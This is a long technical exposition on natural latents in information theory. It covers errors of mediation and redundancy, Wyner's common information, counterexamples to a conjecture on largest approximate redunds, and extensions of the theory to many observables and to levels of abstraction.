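The whole stochastic frontier is known for this source. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran relate the three errors to a coding problem of Gray and Wyner, in which an encoder sends one common message to two receivers and a private message to each. One receiver must recover X and the other Y. The redundancy error I(Λ;Y|X) is the number of bits that the first receiver gets beyond the H(X) it needs, and the mediation error is the number sent in total beyond H(X,Y). *Gray–Wyner and Mutual Information Regions for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources* (2022) determines which message rates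 are possible for the binary source, and therefore which stochastic errors are possible.

### Allowing a little more mediation error

The counterexample depends on holding the mediation error exactly fixed, according to the comment that presented it. If med(Γ) may exceed med(Λ) by up to a fixed amount η, the constant latent qualifies when λ·I(X;Y) ≤ η. In this family, the redundancy error then grows by a factor of at most I(X;Y)/η, which is 10 at q = 0.11 and η = 0.05. If med(Γ) may instead be up to K times med(Λ), with K > 1, the factor is at most K/(K−1), which is 2 for K = 2.

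Other latents on the same source refute both relaxations in general. The hidden bit W, constructed in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, refutes the constant-factor version. W has zero mediation error, and any multiple of zero is zero, so Γ must mediate exactly too. Γ therefore cannot be constant, and every non-constant function has a redundancy error of at least h(q), which approaches 1 bit as q approaches 1/2. But W's redundancy error, 2h(q) − 2h(a), approaches zero, because a also approaches 1/2. It is 0.028 bits at q = 0.49, about 35 times smaller than the best function's, and about 350 times smaller at q = 0.499.

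For the additive version, let q be small and let Λ be a copy of X that further noise flips with probability b. Its mediation error is at most h(b), because that is all the uncertainty about X that remains given Λ. Its only redundancy error is

I(Λ;X|Y) = h(b + q(1−2b)) − h(b) ≤ q(1−2b) log((1−b)/b).

At b = 0.1, the mediation error is at most 0.47 bits and the redundancy error is at most 2.54q. The constant latent has a mediation error of almost 1 bit, so allowing an extra half bit would still exclude it. Any other function has a redundancy error of at least h(q), which is roughly q log(1/q) for small q. The ratio of h(q) to 2.54q is about 4.5 at q = 0.001 and 8.4 at q = 0.000001, and it grows without limit as q shrinks.

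This happens because X and Y rarely differ, so when they do, an exact copy of X carries about log(1/q) bits of surprise for someone who sees only Y. A copy that is wrong 10% of the time never carries more than about log 10 bits.

By choosing a smaller b, we can make all the noisy copy's errors as small as we like, and the factor still grows without bound as q shrinks. So we cannot bound red(Γ) by a fixed multiple of red(Λ), even if we allow med(Γ) to be a large multiple of Λ's total error. W shows that we likewise cannot bound med(Γ) by a fixed multiple of med(Λ), even if we allow red(Γ) to be a large multiple of that total. The total-error theorem bounds each error of Γ by C times the total error of Λ, but neither bound can depend on the corresponding error of Λ alone.

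The growth in the noisy-copy example is only logarithmic, so it does not rule out a bound in which redundancy grows by a factor of order log(1/red(Λ)). The participant who proposed the exact version accepted that it was false and planned to write up a weaker conjecture.

### Weighted sums

The comment suggested another strengthening, which is to compare weighted sums

w · med + red

for any positive weight w. Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1, and it already implies a result for every other fixed weight. If w is at least 1, then

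w·med(Γ) + red(Γ) ≤ w·[med(Γ) + red(Γ)]
≤ w·C·[med(Λ) + red(Λ)]
≤ w·C·[w·med(Λ) + red(Λ)].

If w is less than 1, the same steps give a factor of C/w. With C = 7, the factor is therefore at most 14 for any weight between 1/2 and 2.

But no single factor works for all weights. On the binary source, the lowest weighted sum of any function is the smaller of w·I(X;Y), which the constant achieves, and h(q), which a copy achieves. At q = 0.49 and w = 3,500, both are about 1. W has no mediation error for the weight to multiply, so its weighted sum is still 0.028, and the factor for this weight must be at least 35. If we let q approach 1/2 and choose w so that the constant and the copy remain equally good, the required factor grows roughly as 0.59√w.

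With very small weights, a stochastic latent can also have a smaller weighted sum than the constant or the copy, though this gap grows much more slowly. If w = h(q) for a small q, the constant and the copy again have nearly equal weighted sums. The noisy copy is stochastic, and with the best choice of b its weighted sum is about 2.6 times smaller than theirs at q = 10⁻⁶ and about 26 times smaller at q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

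So the best factor for a large weight w is between about 0.59√w and C·w. At w = 3,500 and C = 7, that range is 35 to 24,500. A sharper theorem would establish how the factor depends on w.

### The sum or the largest error

Wentworth and Lorell often bound every error by the same ε. Harwood and Gillen state the conjecture this way too, although their figure of 1.82 is a ratio of sums of errors. The best constant depends on whether we bound each error or the sum of the errors.

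For the binary source at q = 0.174, I(X;Y) is about 0.333 bits and h(q) is about 0.667 bits. The constant function has a mediation error of about 0.333 bits. For any other function, the two redundancy errors add up to at least about 0.667 bits, so at least one of them is about 0.333 bits or more. Every function therefore has at least one error of about 0.333 bits or more.

A stochastic latent can spread its error more evenly. If we use the constant half the time and each copy a quarter of the time, and record the choice, all three errors are 0.167 bits. A latent Λ of the kind found in the numerical searches does better. It agrees with X and Y with probability 0.895 when they are equal, and is a fair coin toss when they differ. Each of its three errors is about 0.092 bits, and the largest error of the best function is about 3.6 times that.

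This rules out the bounds of 2ε and 3ε that Wentworth and Lorell named when they offered the bounty, even when each observable is a single bit. For single bits, a factor of 2 between total errors is enough, which gives a factor of at most 6 between largest errors. The best factor for largest errors is therefore between 3.6 and 6.

### Long runs of independent draws

Functions can also divide their error between mediation and redundancy if they apply to many draws at once. If Γ is the value of X in the first of ten independent draws from the binary source at q = 0.11, its mediation error is 9 × 0.50 = 4.5 bits and its redundancy error is 0.50 bits. A stochastic latent that reveals each of the ten values of X with probability 0.1 has the same errors.

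A theorem of Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran extends this to every stochastic latent. In Gács and Körner's setup, one observer sees n draws of X and the other sees the matching n draws of Y. The theorem adds a helper who sees both runs and sends each observer a message. The observers must then agree on a common string. For any latent Λ on a single draw, messages of about n·I(Λ;Y|X) bits to the X observer and n·I(Λ;X|Y) bits to the Y observer are enough, and about n·I(X;Y|Λ) bits of mutual information remain between the runs given the string.

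The proof prepares a random list of about 2^(n·I(X,Y;Λ)) strings that look like runs of Λ. The helper picks one that fits both runs. Each observer's own run rules out most of the list, so the helper's message only has to identify the chosen string among those that remain.

The string is a function of the two runs, and the length of each message limits the string's conditional entropy given the corresponding run. The string's three deterministic errors per draw can therefore be made arbitrarily close to the three stochastic errors of Λ. The separate bounds that fail for a single pair hold here with a factor of 1, up to a small allowance per draw. Stochastic errors also add up across independent draws, so the ratio of 1.82 at q = 0.11 falls towards 1 as the run grows.

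The allowance applies to each draw, so it can still add up to many bits over a long run. The theorem also requires the pairs to be independent of one another. Two batches of tosses of a coin with an unknown bias do not qualify, because the same bias affects every toss.

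## Do a largest redundant variable and a smallest mediator always exist?

A deterministic natural latent is, up to its errors, both the largest deterministic redund and the smallest mediator. Many pairs of observables have no good natural latent but might still have a largest redund or a smallest mediator.

We call a latent Λ at least as large as Λ′ if Λ determines Λ′, meaning H(Λ′|Λ) = 0. Two latents that determine each other differ only in the labels of their values, so we treat them as the same. Some latents are not comparable. For example, in the doubly symmetric binary source, neither X nor Y determines the other.

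### Redunds combine, but mediators do not

A largest exact deterministic redund always exists. If the observables X and Y each determine both Γ and Γ′, then each also determines the pair (Γ,Γ′), which is at least as large as either member. Combining all the exact redunds in this way gives the Gács–Körner common part J. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) gives the same result for any number of observables and notes that the largest common variable is unique up to relabelling.

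No corresponding operation combines two mediators into a smaller one. Wentworth and Lorell show how much this matters with a short argument. Suppose M is an exact mediator that every exact mediator determines.

1. X is itself an exact mediator. Once we know X, there is no uncertainty about it left for Y to reduce, so I(X;Y|X) = 0. Therefore X determines M.
2. Y is an exact mediator for the same reason, so Y determines M.
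3. M is therefore a function of X and also a function of Y, which makes it an exact deterministic redund. Since M also mediates, it is an exact natural latent.

Conversely, every exact mediator determines an exact deterministic natural latent. A smallest mediator therefore exists exactly when an exact natural latent does.

In the binary source, X, Y and the hidden bit W are all exact mediators. None can be reduced further, because the only smaller latent a single bit determines is the constant, which does not mediate. But none of the three determines the others, so there is no smallest mediator.

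Ignoring private noise does not make a smallest mediator exist in more cases. We could call an exact mediator M smallest if it gives no information about the observables beyond what any other exact mediator M′ gives, that is, if I(M;X,Y|M′) = 0. Taking M′ = X gives I(M;Y|X) = 0, and taking M′ = Y gives I(M;X|Y) = 0. M is then an exact stochastic natural latent, which exists under the same condition as before.

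### The smallest mediator in bits

Wyner compared mediators by a number instead. His common information is the smallest amount of information about the observables that an exact mediator can carry:

C_W(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;Λ), over all Λ with I(X;Y|Λ) = 0.

*Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) describes Wyner's common information as the shared randomness per draw that two separate processors need to generate many independent copies of (X,Y) almost exactly. It equals the least mutual information a mediator can have with (X,Y), and some mediator always attains that minimum, whether or not a smallest mediator exists.

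The information that an exact mediator carries about the observables is I(X;Y) plus its two redundancy errors, so C_W is at least I(X;Y). For an upper bound, we take Λ = X, which carries H(X) bits, or Λ = Y, which carries H(Y). With the common part included, the full chain is

H(J) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C_W(X;Y) ≤ min[ H(X), H(Y) ].

The first gap is I(X;Y|J), and the second is the lowest total redundancy error of any exact mediator. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out that H(J), I(X;Y) and C_W are equal exactly when an exact natural latent exists. In fact, one exists if either gap is zero. If I(X;Y|J) = 0, then J is a natural latent. If C_W = I(X;Y), then the mediator that attains C_W has no redundancy error, so it is a natural latent.

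Here are three examples, in bits.

| Observables | H(J) | I(X;Y) | C_W | min[H(X), H(Y)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier table with two independent blocks | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.90 |
| Binary source, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Two cards drawn from a deck of three | 0 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

In the last row, X and Y are different cards, and all six ordered pairs are equally likely. Given any value of an exact mediator Λ, X and Y are independent, so the possible pairs form a rectangle in the table. The cells with X = Y are empty, so the rectangle has at most two cells. Given Λ, at most one bit of uncertainty about the pair therefore remains, so Λ must carry at least log 6 − 1 = log 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A copy of either card carries exactly that much. The two copies tie for the minimum under Wyner's measure, but each leaves one bit of uncertainty about the other, so there is no smallest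 mediator.

Bruno and Vaccaro use the same rectangles to show that C_W is hard to compute. They reduce a known NP-hard problem, finding the largest rectangle of filled cells in a table, to computing C_W. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute C_W for every table, even to within 1/(8N²) bits, where N is the number of positive cells. The problem stays hard for tables with no zeros. The largest exact redund is easier to compute, because it only requires finding the connected components of a graph.

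For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, there is a formula. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates that the best exact mediator has a redundancy error of ½ log(1+ρ) bits for each observable. This rises to half a bit as ρ approaches 1, then drops to zero when the variables are identical. If we allow some mediation error, the lowest possible redundancy error per observable becomes

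½ log( (1+ρ)/(1+r) ),

where r is the correlation at which two Gaussian variables share exactly the allowed amount of information. The three errors are equal at r = ρ/(1+ρ). For ρ close to 1, each is then about 0.21 bits, and no latent can bring all three below that.

### The conjecture about a largest approximate redund

Even when small errors are allowed, a smallest mediator may not exist, because X and Y would still have to nearly determine it. A largest approximate redundant variable seemed more likely to exist, because a largest exact one always does. In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* for a proof that a largest approximate one always exists too.

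Call Γ an ε-redund if I(Γ;Y|X) and I(Γ;X|Y) are both at most ε. The conjecture says that there is a constant c such that, for any two observables and any ε, some latent Ω satisfies three conditions:

- *Redundancy:* I(Ω;Y|X) ≤ cε and I(Ω;X|Y) ≤ cε.
- *Maximality:* I(Γ;X,Y|Ω) ≤ cε for every ε-redund Γ.
- *Approximate determinism:* H(Ω|X,Y) ≤ cε.

The post allows a different constant for each condition, and small ones such as 2 or 3 would certainly have qualified. The bounds had to hold for both large and small ε, and a single Ω had to work for every Γ, including noisy ones.

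A proof would also have settled the question of whether stochastic natural latents imply deterministic ones. Let Λ be a stochastic natural latent with all its errors at most ε. It is an ε-redund, so maximality applies to it. Redundancy and determinism together give H(Ω|X) ≤ 2cε and H(Ω|Y) ≤ 2cε. For mediation,

I(X;Y|Ω) ≤ I(X;Λ|Ω) + I(X;Y|Λ,Ω)
≤ cε + I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Ω|Y)
≤ (3c + 1)ε.

Ω would therefore be a deterministic natural latent with errors proportional to ε. Wentworth and Lorell also hoped that Ω would simplify the numerical search for natural latents.

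The component label cannot serve as Ω in general, because an approximate redund's distribution can vary within a component. One commenter suggested taking Ω to be the collection of all ε-redunds. According to the reply, this is a natural starting point and works in the exact case, but the collection would have much more entropy given the observables than any one redund. Discarding noise could perhaps fix this. The redundancy errors are a more serious obstacle. They are all zero in the exact case, but combining n approximate redunds can bring the total error to nε.

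### "Toxic" shared information

Another commenter proposed a counterexample based on this. Suppose two observables share information that is "toxic", meaning no latent can contain it without also containing information that only one of them has. Now let the observables consist of many independent copies of this pair. A latent that contains the shared information from one copy has a small enough error to qualify as a redund. A largest redund would have to contain the shared information from all the copies, and its error would grow with their number.

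The concrete proposal uses n independent binary sources, (X₁,Y₁) to (Xₙ,Yₙ). Each Xᵢ is a redund with an error of h(q), so we set ε = h(q). By maximality,

H(Xᵢ|Ω) ≤ c·h(q) for every i.

At q = 0.11, this rules out very little. With c = 2, the limit is 1 bit, which even a constant Ω satisfies. The example works only if q is small enough that c·h(q) is below 1 bit.

The commenter also identified a missing step, which is to rule out that Ω could keep most of the information about each Xᵢ while its redundancy error per copy shrank towards zero. The commenter thought this was impossible but did not prove it.

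We can fill the gap with two facts. The first is that redundancy errors at least add up across independent copies:

I(Ω;X|Y) ≥ Σᵢ I(Ω;Xᵢ|Yᵢ),

and likewise with X and Y exchanged. The second concerns a single copy. All four cells of its table are positive, so a latent with no redundancy error at all is pure noise and leaves a full bit of uncertainty about Xᵢ, which is over the limit. A latent over one copy needs only a few values, by the same kind of argument as Csiszár-style bounds on the size of Λ, so some latent attains the lowest redundancy error that the limit allows. That lowest error is a positive number δ, which depends on q and c but not on n. The redundancy errors of Ω therefore total at least nδ, while the conjecture allows only 2c·h(q). With enough copies, no Ω works.

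The counterexample is therefore correct for small q and refutes the conjecture for every constant c. It does not use approximate determinism, so dropping that condition would not make the conjecture true.

### A string that is sometimes erased

A later comment in the thread describes a simpler example. Let X be a string of n fair bits. Y equals X with probability 1 − ε and is blank otherwise.

Each bit of the string is an ε-redund, because X determines it and Y leaves one bit of uncertainty about it with probability ε. Maximality therefore requires Ω to leave at most cε bits of entropy in each bit, so the best guess of a bit from Ω is wrong with probability at most cε/2.

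The obvious way to keep Ω's redundancy error low is to let Ω contain the string only when Y does. But then someone who has X could use Ω to tell whether Y is blank, which is worth about ε log(1/ε) bits. For small ε, that exceeds the limit of cε. Ω must therefore usually contain most of the string even when Y is blank. For someone who sees only a blank Y, Ω then supplies nearly n bits, so

I(Ω;X|Y) ≈ nε.

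The numbers need not be extreme. Take c = 3 and ε = 0.00001. The limit on I(Ω;Y|X) implies that, when Y is blank, a guess based on Ω of any given bit in the string is wrong less than 24% of the time. Ω then supplies at least 0.21 bits about each bit of the string. For a 20-bit string, Ω's redundancy error is at least 4.2ε, more than the 3ε allowed.

For any fixed n, the required factor approaches n as ε shrinks. A factor of n is enough for this pair, because Ω = X has a redundancy error of nε and satisfies the other conditions. Any general theorem must therefore let the errors grow at least in proportion to the number of bits in the observables. The commenter who proposed the toxic example had earlier suggested a numerical test that trains one function to act as Ω and others to act as competing redunds. Such a test could easily miss this failure if the observables have only a few values.

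### Single bits are enough if Ω must be deterministic

With approximate determinism, the conjecture fails even for one binary source. Let Γ be a copy of X that further noise flips with probability 0.1. For small q, the redundancy error of Γ is at most 2.54q, as we saw when comparing mediation and redundancy separately. We set ε = 2.54q.

A constant Ω fails because it leaves unexplained the 0.53 bits that Γ carries about X. Every other function of X and Y has redundancy errors that total at least h(q), and h(q)/ε grows without limit as q shrinks. Allowing Ω a little randomness does not help. If its entropy given the observables is at most cε, then H(Ω|X) and H(Ω|Y) are at most 2cε each. But by maximality Ω predicts X almost perfectly, and the prediction must differ from X or from Y whenever X and Y differ. The two conditional entropies therefore total at least ½h(2q), which exceeds 4cε for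 small q.

The growth in this example is only logarithmic in 1/q, whereas in the erased-string example it is proportional to the number of bits. But this example still shows that noisy redunds can contain information that no nearly deterministic redund with comparable error can contain.

### What could replace the conjecture

The most important intended consequence still holds despite the refutation, because Lorell's theorem proves it without using a largest redund. One reader of the announcement asked whether anyone had made progress on redunds, either by proving the conjecture or by stating it better. The counterexamples rule out a proof with fixed constants, so only a restated conjecture could be proved.

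If the observables have a deterministic natural latent with all its errors at most ε, that latent can serve as Ω. The observables determine it up to ε bits, and the stochastic theorem for mediators and redunds gives I(Γ;X,Y|Ω) ≤ 3ε for every ε-redund Γ that is conditionally independent of the latent given the observables. The erased string has no such latent when n is large. A copy of X has a redundancy error of nε, and a constant latent leaves nearly n bits of mutual information unexplained.

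The commenter with the toxic example guessed that largest redunds might exist only for observables with a sparse, hierarchical structure. Another participant linked to an impossibility result about redundant information. Someone replied that the result probably did not apply, because Ω only has to contain what other redunds contain, which may be less than everything the observables share.

The toxic example's author also suggested limiting a redund's error to a proportion of its entropy, so that a redund carrying more shared information can have more error. This handles the erased string, where X has n times the error of a single bit but also n times the entropy. But it fails when a latent can use clean shared information to offset information with a higher error rate.

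Suppose a latent qualifies if its errors are at most 0.001% of its entropy. X and Y share a million bits exactly. X also contains a much longer string, and Y is missing each bit of that string independently with probability 0.1%. A latent made of the million shared bits and any 10,000 bits of the string has an error of 10 bits, just under 0.001% of its entropy. Every such group of 10,000 qualifies, so a largest redundant variable would have to contain nearly all of the string. But as the string gets longer, the million shared bits become a negligible fraction of the total, and the error of a latent that copies everything approaches 0.1% of its entropy, a hundred times the limit.

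## What changes with more than two observables?

Most data come in more than two pieces, such as the pixels of a picture or repeated tosses of a coin. Mediation extends to n observables in an obvious way, but redundancy can be extended in several ways.

Write X for the whole set X₁, …, Xₙ and X₋ᵢ for all of them except Xᵢ. Λ mediates if all n observables are independent of one another given Λ. The error is again the KL divergence from the true distribution to the factored one:

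D( P[X,Λ] ‖ P[Λ] ∏ᵢ P[Xᵢ|Λ] ) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|Λ) − H(X|Λ).

The mediation error is the total correlation given Λ, written TC(X|Λ). For two observables, it equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ). For more than two, it can count the same information several times. For example, if all n observables are copies of one fair bit, a constant latent has a mediation error of n − 1 bits.

For redundancy, we have to decide how much of the data we can lose and still recover Λ.

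| | Stochastic error for each i | Deterministic error for each i |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: all observables except Xᵢ are available | I(Λ;Xᵢ given X₋ᵢ) | H(Λ given X₋ᵢ) |
| Strong: only Xᵢ is available | I(Λ;X₋ᵢ given Xᵢ) | H(Λ given Xᵢ) |

The total error is the mediation error plus all n redundancy errors of the chosen kind. There are also intermediate versions of redundancy, in which Λ must be recoverable from the remaining observables after any d are removed. Weak redundancy is the case d = 1, and strong redundancy is d = n − 1. The condition gets harder to meet as d increases.

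Wentworth and Lorell switched from weak to strong redundancy between the March and September 2025 versions of their paper, and their example of a bicycle's colour changed too. In the March version, the colour qualifies because we can still see it with any one pixel hidden. In the September version, the observables are small patches of the bicycle, and each patch must show the colour by itself.

### Two bits spread over three observables

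Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let

X₁ = A, X₂ = (A,B), X₃ = B.

Any two of these observables determine both bits, so the latent (A,B) satisfies weak redundancy exactly. It also mediates exactly, because it determines all the observables. So (A,B) is an exact natural latent under weak redundancy, even though X₁ carries no information about B.

Under strong redundancy, X₁ and X₃ would each have to determine the latent. They are independent, so the latent can only be a constant, or pure noise if we allow stochastic latents. A constant leaves a mediation error of 2 bits.

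Small errors do not help here. For this distribution, the mediation error of any latent simplifies to H(A|Λ) + H(B|Λ). The strong redundancy errors are I(Λ;B|A) for X₁, zero for X₂ and I(Λ;A|B) for X₃. Since A and B are independent,

I(Λ;B|A) = 1 − H(B|A,Λ) ≥ 1 − H(B|Λ),

and the same holds with A and B exchanged. Adding everything up gives a total error of at least 2 bits for every latent, so the constant is as good as any.

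The choice also affects translation between agents. In the example, every exact mediator Λ must have H(A|Λ) = H(B|Λ) = 0, so it determines both bits. If Alice uses (A,B), her latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, even though hers fails strong redundancy. So the theorem that only natural latents give this guarantee, which Wentworth and Lorell state only for two observables, is false for three under strong redundancy.

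The theorem extends under weak redundancy. Any n − 1 observables form an exact mediator, because once we know them, only one observable is left to vary. Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X₋ᵢ, all the observables except Xᵢ, as his latent for any i. If Alice's latent has to be recoverable from every such choice, it must satisfy weak redundancy. When there are more than two observables, a single one is generally not a mediator for the others.

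### Which outcomes must share a latent value

For two observables, we found exact natural latents by drawing a graph and labelling its connected components. We can do the same for n observables if we make each possible outcome (x₁, …, xₙ) a point in the graph.

For weak redundancy, we join two outcomes if they differ in only one observable. The other n − 1 observables have the same values in both, so an exact redund must have the same distribution given either outcome. For strong redundancy, we join two outcomes if they agree on at least one observable. In each case, let J label the connected component that contains the outcome. By the same reasoning as for a pair, an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given J.

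If every combination of values has positive probability, we can get from any outcome to any other by changing one observable at a time, so J is constant even under weak redundancy. As Wentworth and Lorell note in *Natural Latents: The Math*, such a distribution therefore has an exact natural latent only if the observables are all independent.

The parity of n independent fair bits, which records whether the number of ones is even or odd, depends on every bit but fails every condition for a natural latent. Given any n − 1 of the bits, the parity is equally likely to be even or odd, so each weak redundancy error is one bit. The mediation error is also one bit, because the parity and any n − 1 bits together determine the remaining bit. A constant latent has zero error on every condition.

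Unlike the parity, the majority of 1,001 fair tosses can usually be determined with one toss missing. The missing toss matters only if the other 1,000 are tied, so the average uncertainty about the majority is about 0.025 bits.

If the number of ones among the n bits is always even, any n − 1 bits determine the last, so the full record of the bits is an exact natural latent under weak redundancy. Its entropy is n − 1 bits, although the total correlation among the observables is only 1 bit. With two observables, the entropy of a natural latent is close to their mutual information, but with more than two, total correlation does not limit the entropy in this way under weak redundancy.

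The same distribution shows that the earlier bound for mediators and redunds has to grow with n. If the mediator is a constant, with an error of 1 bit, and the redund is the complete record, with no error, then combining diagrams gives a bound of n bits. The true value is n − 1 bits, which also grows with n.

Some latents satisfy an intermediate condition but not the strong one. Suppose a and b are independent, uniformly random integers from 0 to 6, and Xᵢ is the remainder of a + ib on division by 7, for i from 1 to 5. Any two observables determine the pair (a,b), while a single observable leaves seven equally likely pairs. The latent (a,b) can therefore still be recovered after losing any three observables, but not after losing four.

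| Observables | Exact weak natural latent | Mediation error of the constant |
|---|---|---|
| A, (A,B), B | (A,B), 2 bits | 2 |
| n independent fair bits | constant | 0 |
| n bits, number of ones always even | all the bits, n − 1 bits | 1 |
| Five remainders modulo 7 | (a,b), 5.6 bits | 8.4 |

With at least three observables, the graph for strong redundancy is connected in every row. So only the independent bits have an exact natural latent under strong redundancy.

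### A theorem for any number of observables

Lorell proved that if two observables have a good stochastic natural latent, they also have a good deterministic one. A contributor to the discussion then set out to extend the theorem, expecting this to be fairly straightforward.

The same comment by Claude Opus 5 that refuted the separate bounds for mediation and redundancy also advised caution here. It listed four tools in the proof with the constant 698 that are specific to two variables:

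- Maximal correlation compares a function of X with a function of Y.
- A bilinear form takes two functions as its inputs and is linear in each.
- The version of Hölder's inequality in the proof bounds a product of two factors.
- The proof compares the joint distribution with the product of its two marginals.

Each tool might have a version for n variables, but a bound for two functions does not automatically give a bound for n. In the example with A and B, X₁ and X₃ are independent, so every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. The dependence appears only when X₂ is included.

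In August 2026, the contributor announced a proof in Lean for any number of observables, written mainly with GPT-5.6. In its weak form, the theorem has a factor Cₙ that depends only on n, such that for any n finite observables some function Γ of them satisfies

TC(X|Γ) + Σᵢ H(Γ|X₋ᵢ) ≤ Cₙ · [ TC(X|Λ) + Σᵢ I(Λ;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) ]

for every latent Λ. The contributor had read the formal statements and definitions and was satisfied with them, but had meant to prove the result for strong redundancy. The mismatch came to light when someone asked which errors the theorem added up. An update then added formal proofs for strong redundancy and for every condition in between.

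The announced bound depends on the number of observables. Whether it has to grow depends on the kind of redundancy.

### Strong redundancy does not require a growing factor

Under strong redundancy, we can use the pair theorem as a step without extending the tools in its proof. Let C be the constant for pairs, and let S be the total stochastic error of Λ over n observables.

We can split the observables into separate pairs, leaving one out if n is odd. The mediation errors of the pairs add up to at most TC(X|Λ), and each redundancy error is used at most once. Some pair, say X₁ and X₂, therefore has a total error s of at most about 2S/n. By the pair theorem, some function Γ of X₁ and X₂ has a total deterministic error of at most Cs over that pair.

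The other observables nearly determine Γ as well. Because Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, it determines Γ to within (C + 1)s bits, and each Xⱼ already gives nearly all the available information about Λ. Hence

H(Γ|Xⱼ) ≤ I(Λ;X₋ⱼ|Xⱼ) + H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(Λ;X₋ⱼ|Xⱼ) + (C + 1)s.

For mediation, Γ misses at most (C + 1)s bits of what Λ reveals about the data. Replacing Λ by Γ can add that amount once for each observable:

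TC(X|Γ) ≤ TC(X|Λ) + n(C + 1)s.

Altogether, we add (C + 1)s roughly 2n times. Since s is at most about 2S/n, the n cancels. With the odd cases accounted for, the total deterministic error is at most 5(C + 1)S for every n above 2, which is 40S when C = 7.

The argument requires a pair of observables, each of which reveals Λ on its own. Weak redundancy does not guarantee that such a pair exists. In a long series of coin tosses, for example, any two tosses provide very little information about the bias.

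### Weak redundancy does

Those coin tosses also show that the factor must grow under weak redundancy. Let the observables be n single tosses of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let Λ be the bias or a very fine rounding of it. Mediation is exact except for any error from rounding. Leaving out one toss loses about 0.72/n bits of information about the bias, so the n redundancy errors add up to about 0.72 bits however large n is.

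A function Γ of the tosses cannot stay that close. Consider a random path that starts with all tails and turns one randomly chosen tail into a head at each step. After k steps, every record with k heads is equally likely, as in the real data. All head counts from 0 to n are also equally likely under the uniform prior. The total redundancy error of Γ equals the expected number of times its value changes along this path, with each change weighted by the entropy of the toss at that point. If this total is B bits, Γ can change only about B times, up to a constant factor, so it typically stays the same over stretches of around n/B heads.

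The mediation error M limits how long those stretches can be. If the tosses were independent given Γ, the head count would vary by at most about √n around its mean. With a mediation error of M bits, the count can vary by at most about √(n(M + 1)). So n/B cannot be much larger than √(n(M + 1)), which means B²(M + 1) is at least of order n. The total B + M must therefore be at least of order n^(1/3).

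Dividing the head counts into about n^(1/3) ranges achieves this order. With well-chosen ranges, the total error is about 10 bits for 1,000 tosses and about 100 bits for a million, while the bias stays at 0.72. Any theorem that compares total errors under weak redundancy therefore needs a factor that grows at least as fast as n^(1/3). The example doesn't show whether the best factor grows faster than n^(1/3).

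This growth may matter less in practice than it seems. About two-thirds of the 100 bits for a million tosses comes from adding up a million redundancy errors, one for each toss. Losing one toss therefore leaves less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about the range.

### Grouping the observables into two blocks

We can avoid the growing factor by merging the observables into two blocks and treating the blocks as a pair. For two long batches of coin tosses, the pair theorem with C = 7 guarantees a function with a total error of at most about 7 bits, however long the batches are.

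*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* suggests using two or three chunks, and notes that strong redundancy across that few chunks is enough to show that two agents' latents match. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* states its central theorem for a set of variables and its complement, so the theorem applies to any division of the variables into two blocks.

Grouping saves mediation error because it ignores dependence inside each block. If S is one block and T the other,

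TC(X|Λ) = I(X_S;X_T|Λ) + TC(X_S|Λ) + TC(X_T|Λ),

and only the first term counts after grouping. The redundancy condition lies between weak and strong. The loss from seeing only block S is at most the strong error of any observable in S, and at least the weak error of any observable in T.

The natural latent can depend on how we choose the blocks. The example with A and B has three possible groupings, each with a different exact natural latent.

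| Blocks | Exact natural latent | Its mediation error over all three observables |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and (X₂,X₃) | A | 1 bit |
| X₃ and (X₁,X₂) | B | 1 bit |
| X₂ and (X₁,X₃) | (A,B) | 0 |

In the first row, A explains everything the two blocks share. It leaves B unexplained, because both observables that contain B are in the same block.

Two agents who group the same data differently can end up with unrelated latents. Take four bits that are random except that the number of ones is always even. If Alice groups the first two bits against the last two, the parity of either block is an exact natural latent. If Bob groups the first and third against the second and fourth, the parity of either of his blocks is also an exact natural latent, but it is independent of Alice's. The near-uniqueness theorem does not apply because neither parity mediates between the other agent's blocks.

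A natural latent with small errors under strong redundancy rules out such disagreements. Merging observables never raises its errors, so it remains a natural latent for every grouping. If it is deterministic and all its errors are at most ε, then any deterministic natural latent for a particular grouping, also with errors of at most ε, agrees with it to within 3ε bits. The latents from two groupings therefore differ by at most 6ε bits.

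We can therefore use a second grouping as a check. If it gives a substantially different latent, the individual observables have no good deterministic natural latent under strong redundancy. Agreement between a few groupings is weaker evidence, since there are more than eight million ways to divide 24 observables into two blocks.

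## Can natural latents be arranged in levels of abstraction?

Different groupings of the same observables can give different latents, because the observables in each group share different information. We can keep all the latents and record which observables each one concerns, instead of choosing one grouping. Some of these latents may share information, in which case we need another latent above them.

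### Two levels with four observables

Let T, U, V and N₁ to N₄ be independent fair bits, and let

X₁ = (T,U,N₁), X₂ = (T,U,N₂), X₃ = (T,V,N₃), X₄ = (T,V,N₄).

All four observables share T. The first two also share U, the last two also share V, and each has a private bit.

A single latent describes this poorly. Under strong redundancy, an exact redund can contain at most T, which leaves a mediation error of 2 bits, one from U and one from V. Under weak redundancy, (T,U,V) is an exact natural latent, but it combines U and V, which are independent and concern different observables.

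If we take the observables in pairs, the natural latent over X₁ and X₂ is G₁ = (T,U), and the natural latent over X₃ and X₄ is G₂ = (T,V). G₁ and G₂ share one bit, T. If we treat G₁ and G₂ as observables, T is an exact natural latent over them. It explains all the dependence between them, but not all the dependence among the original four observables.

### The redundancy lattice

In a comment, Daniel C proposed a general way to organise such latents.

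1. Label each latent with the groups of observables that approximately determine it, leaving out any group that contains a smaller one on the list. In the example, U has the label {1}{2} and T has the label {1}{2}{3}{4}, which is strong redundancy. Weak redundancy over four observables is the label {1,2,3}{1,2,4}{1,3,4}{2,3,4}.
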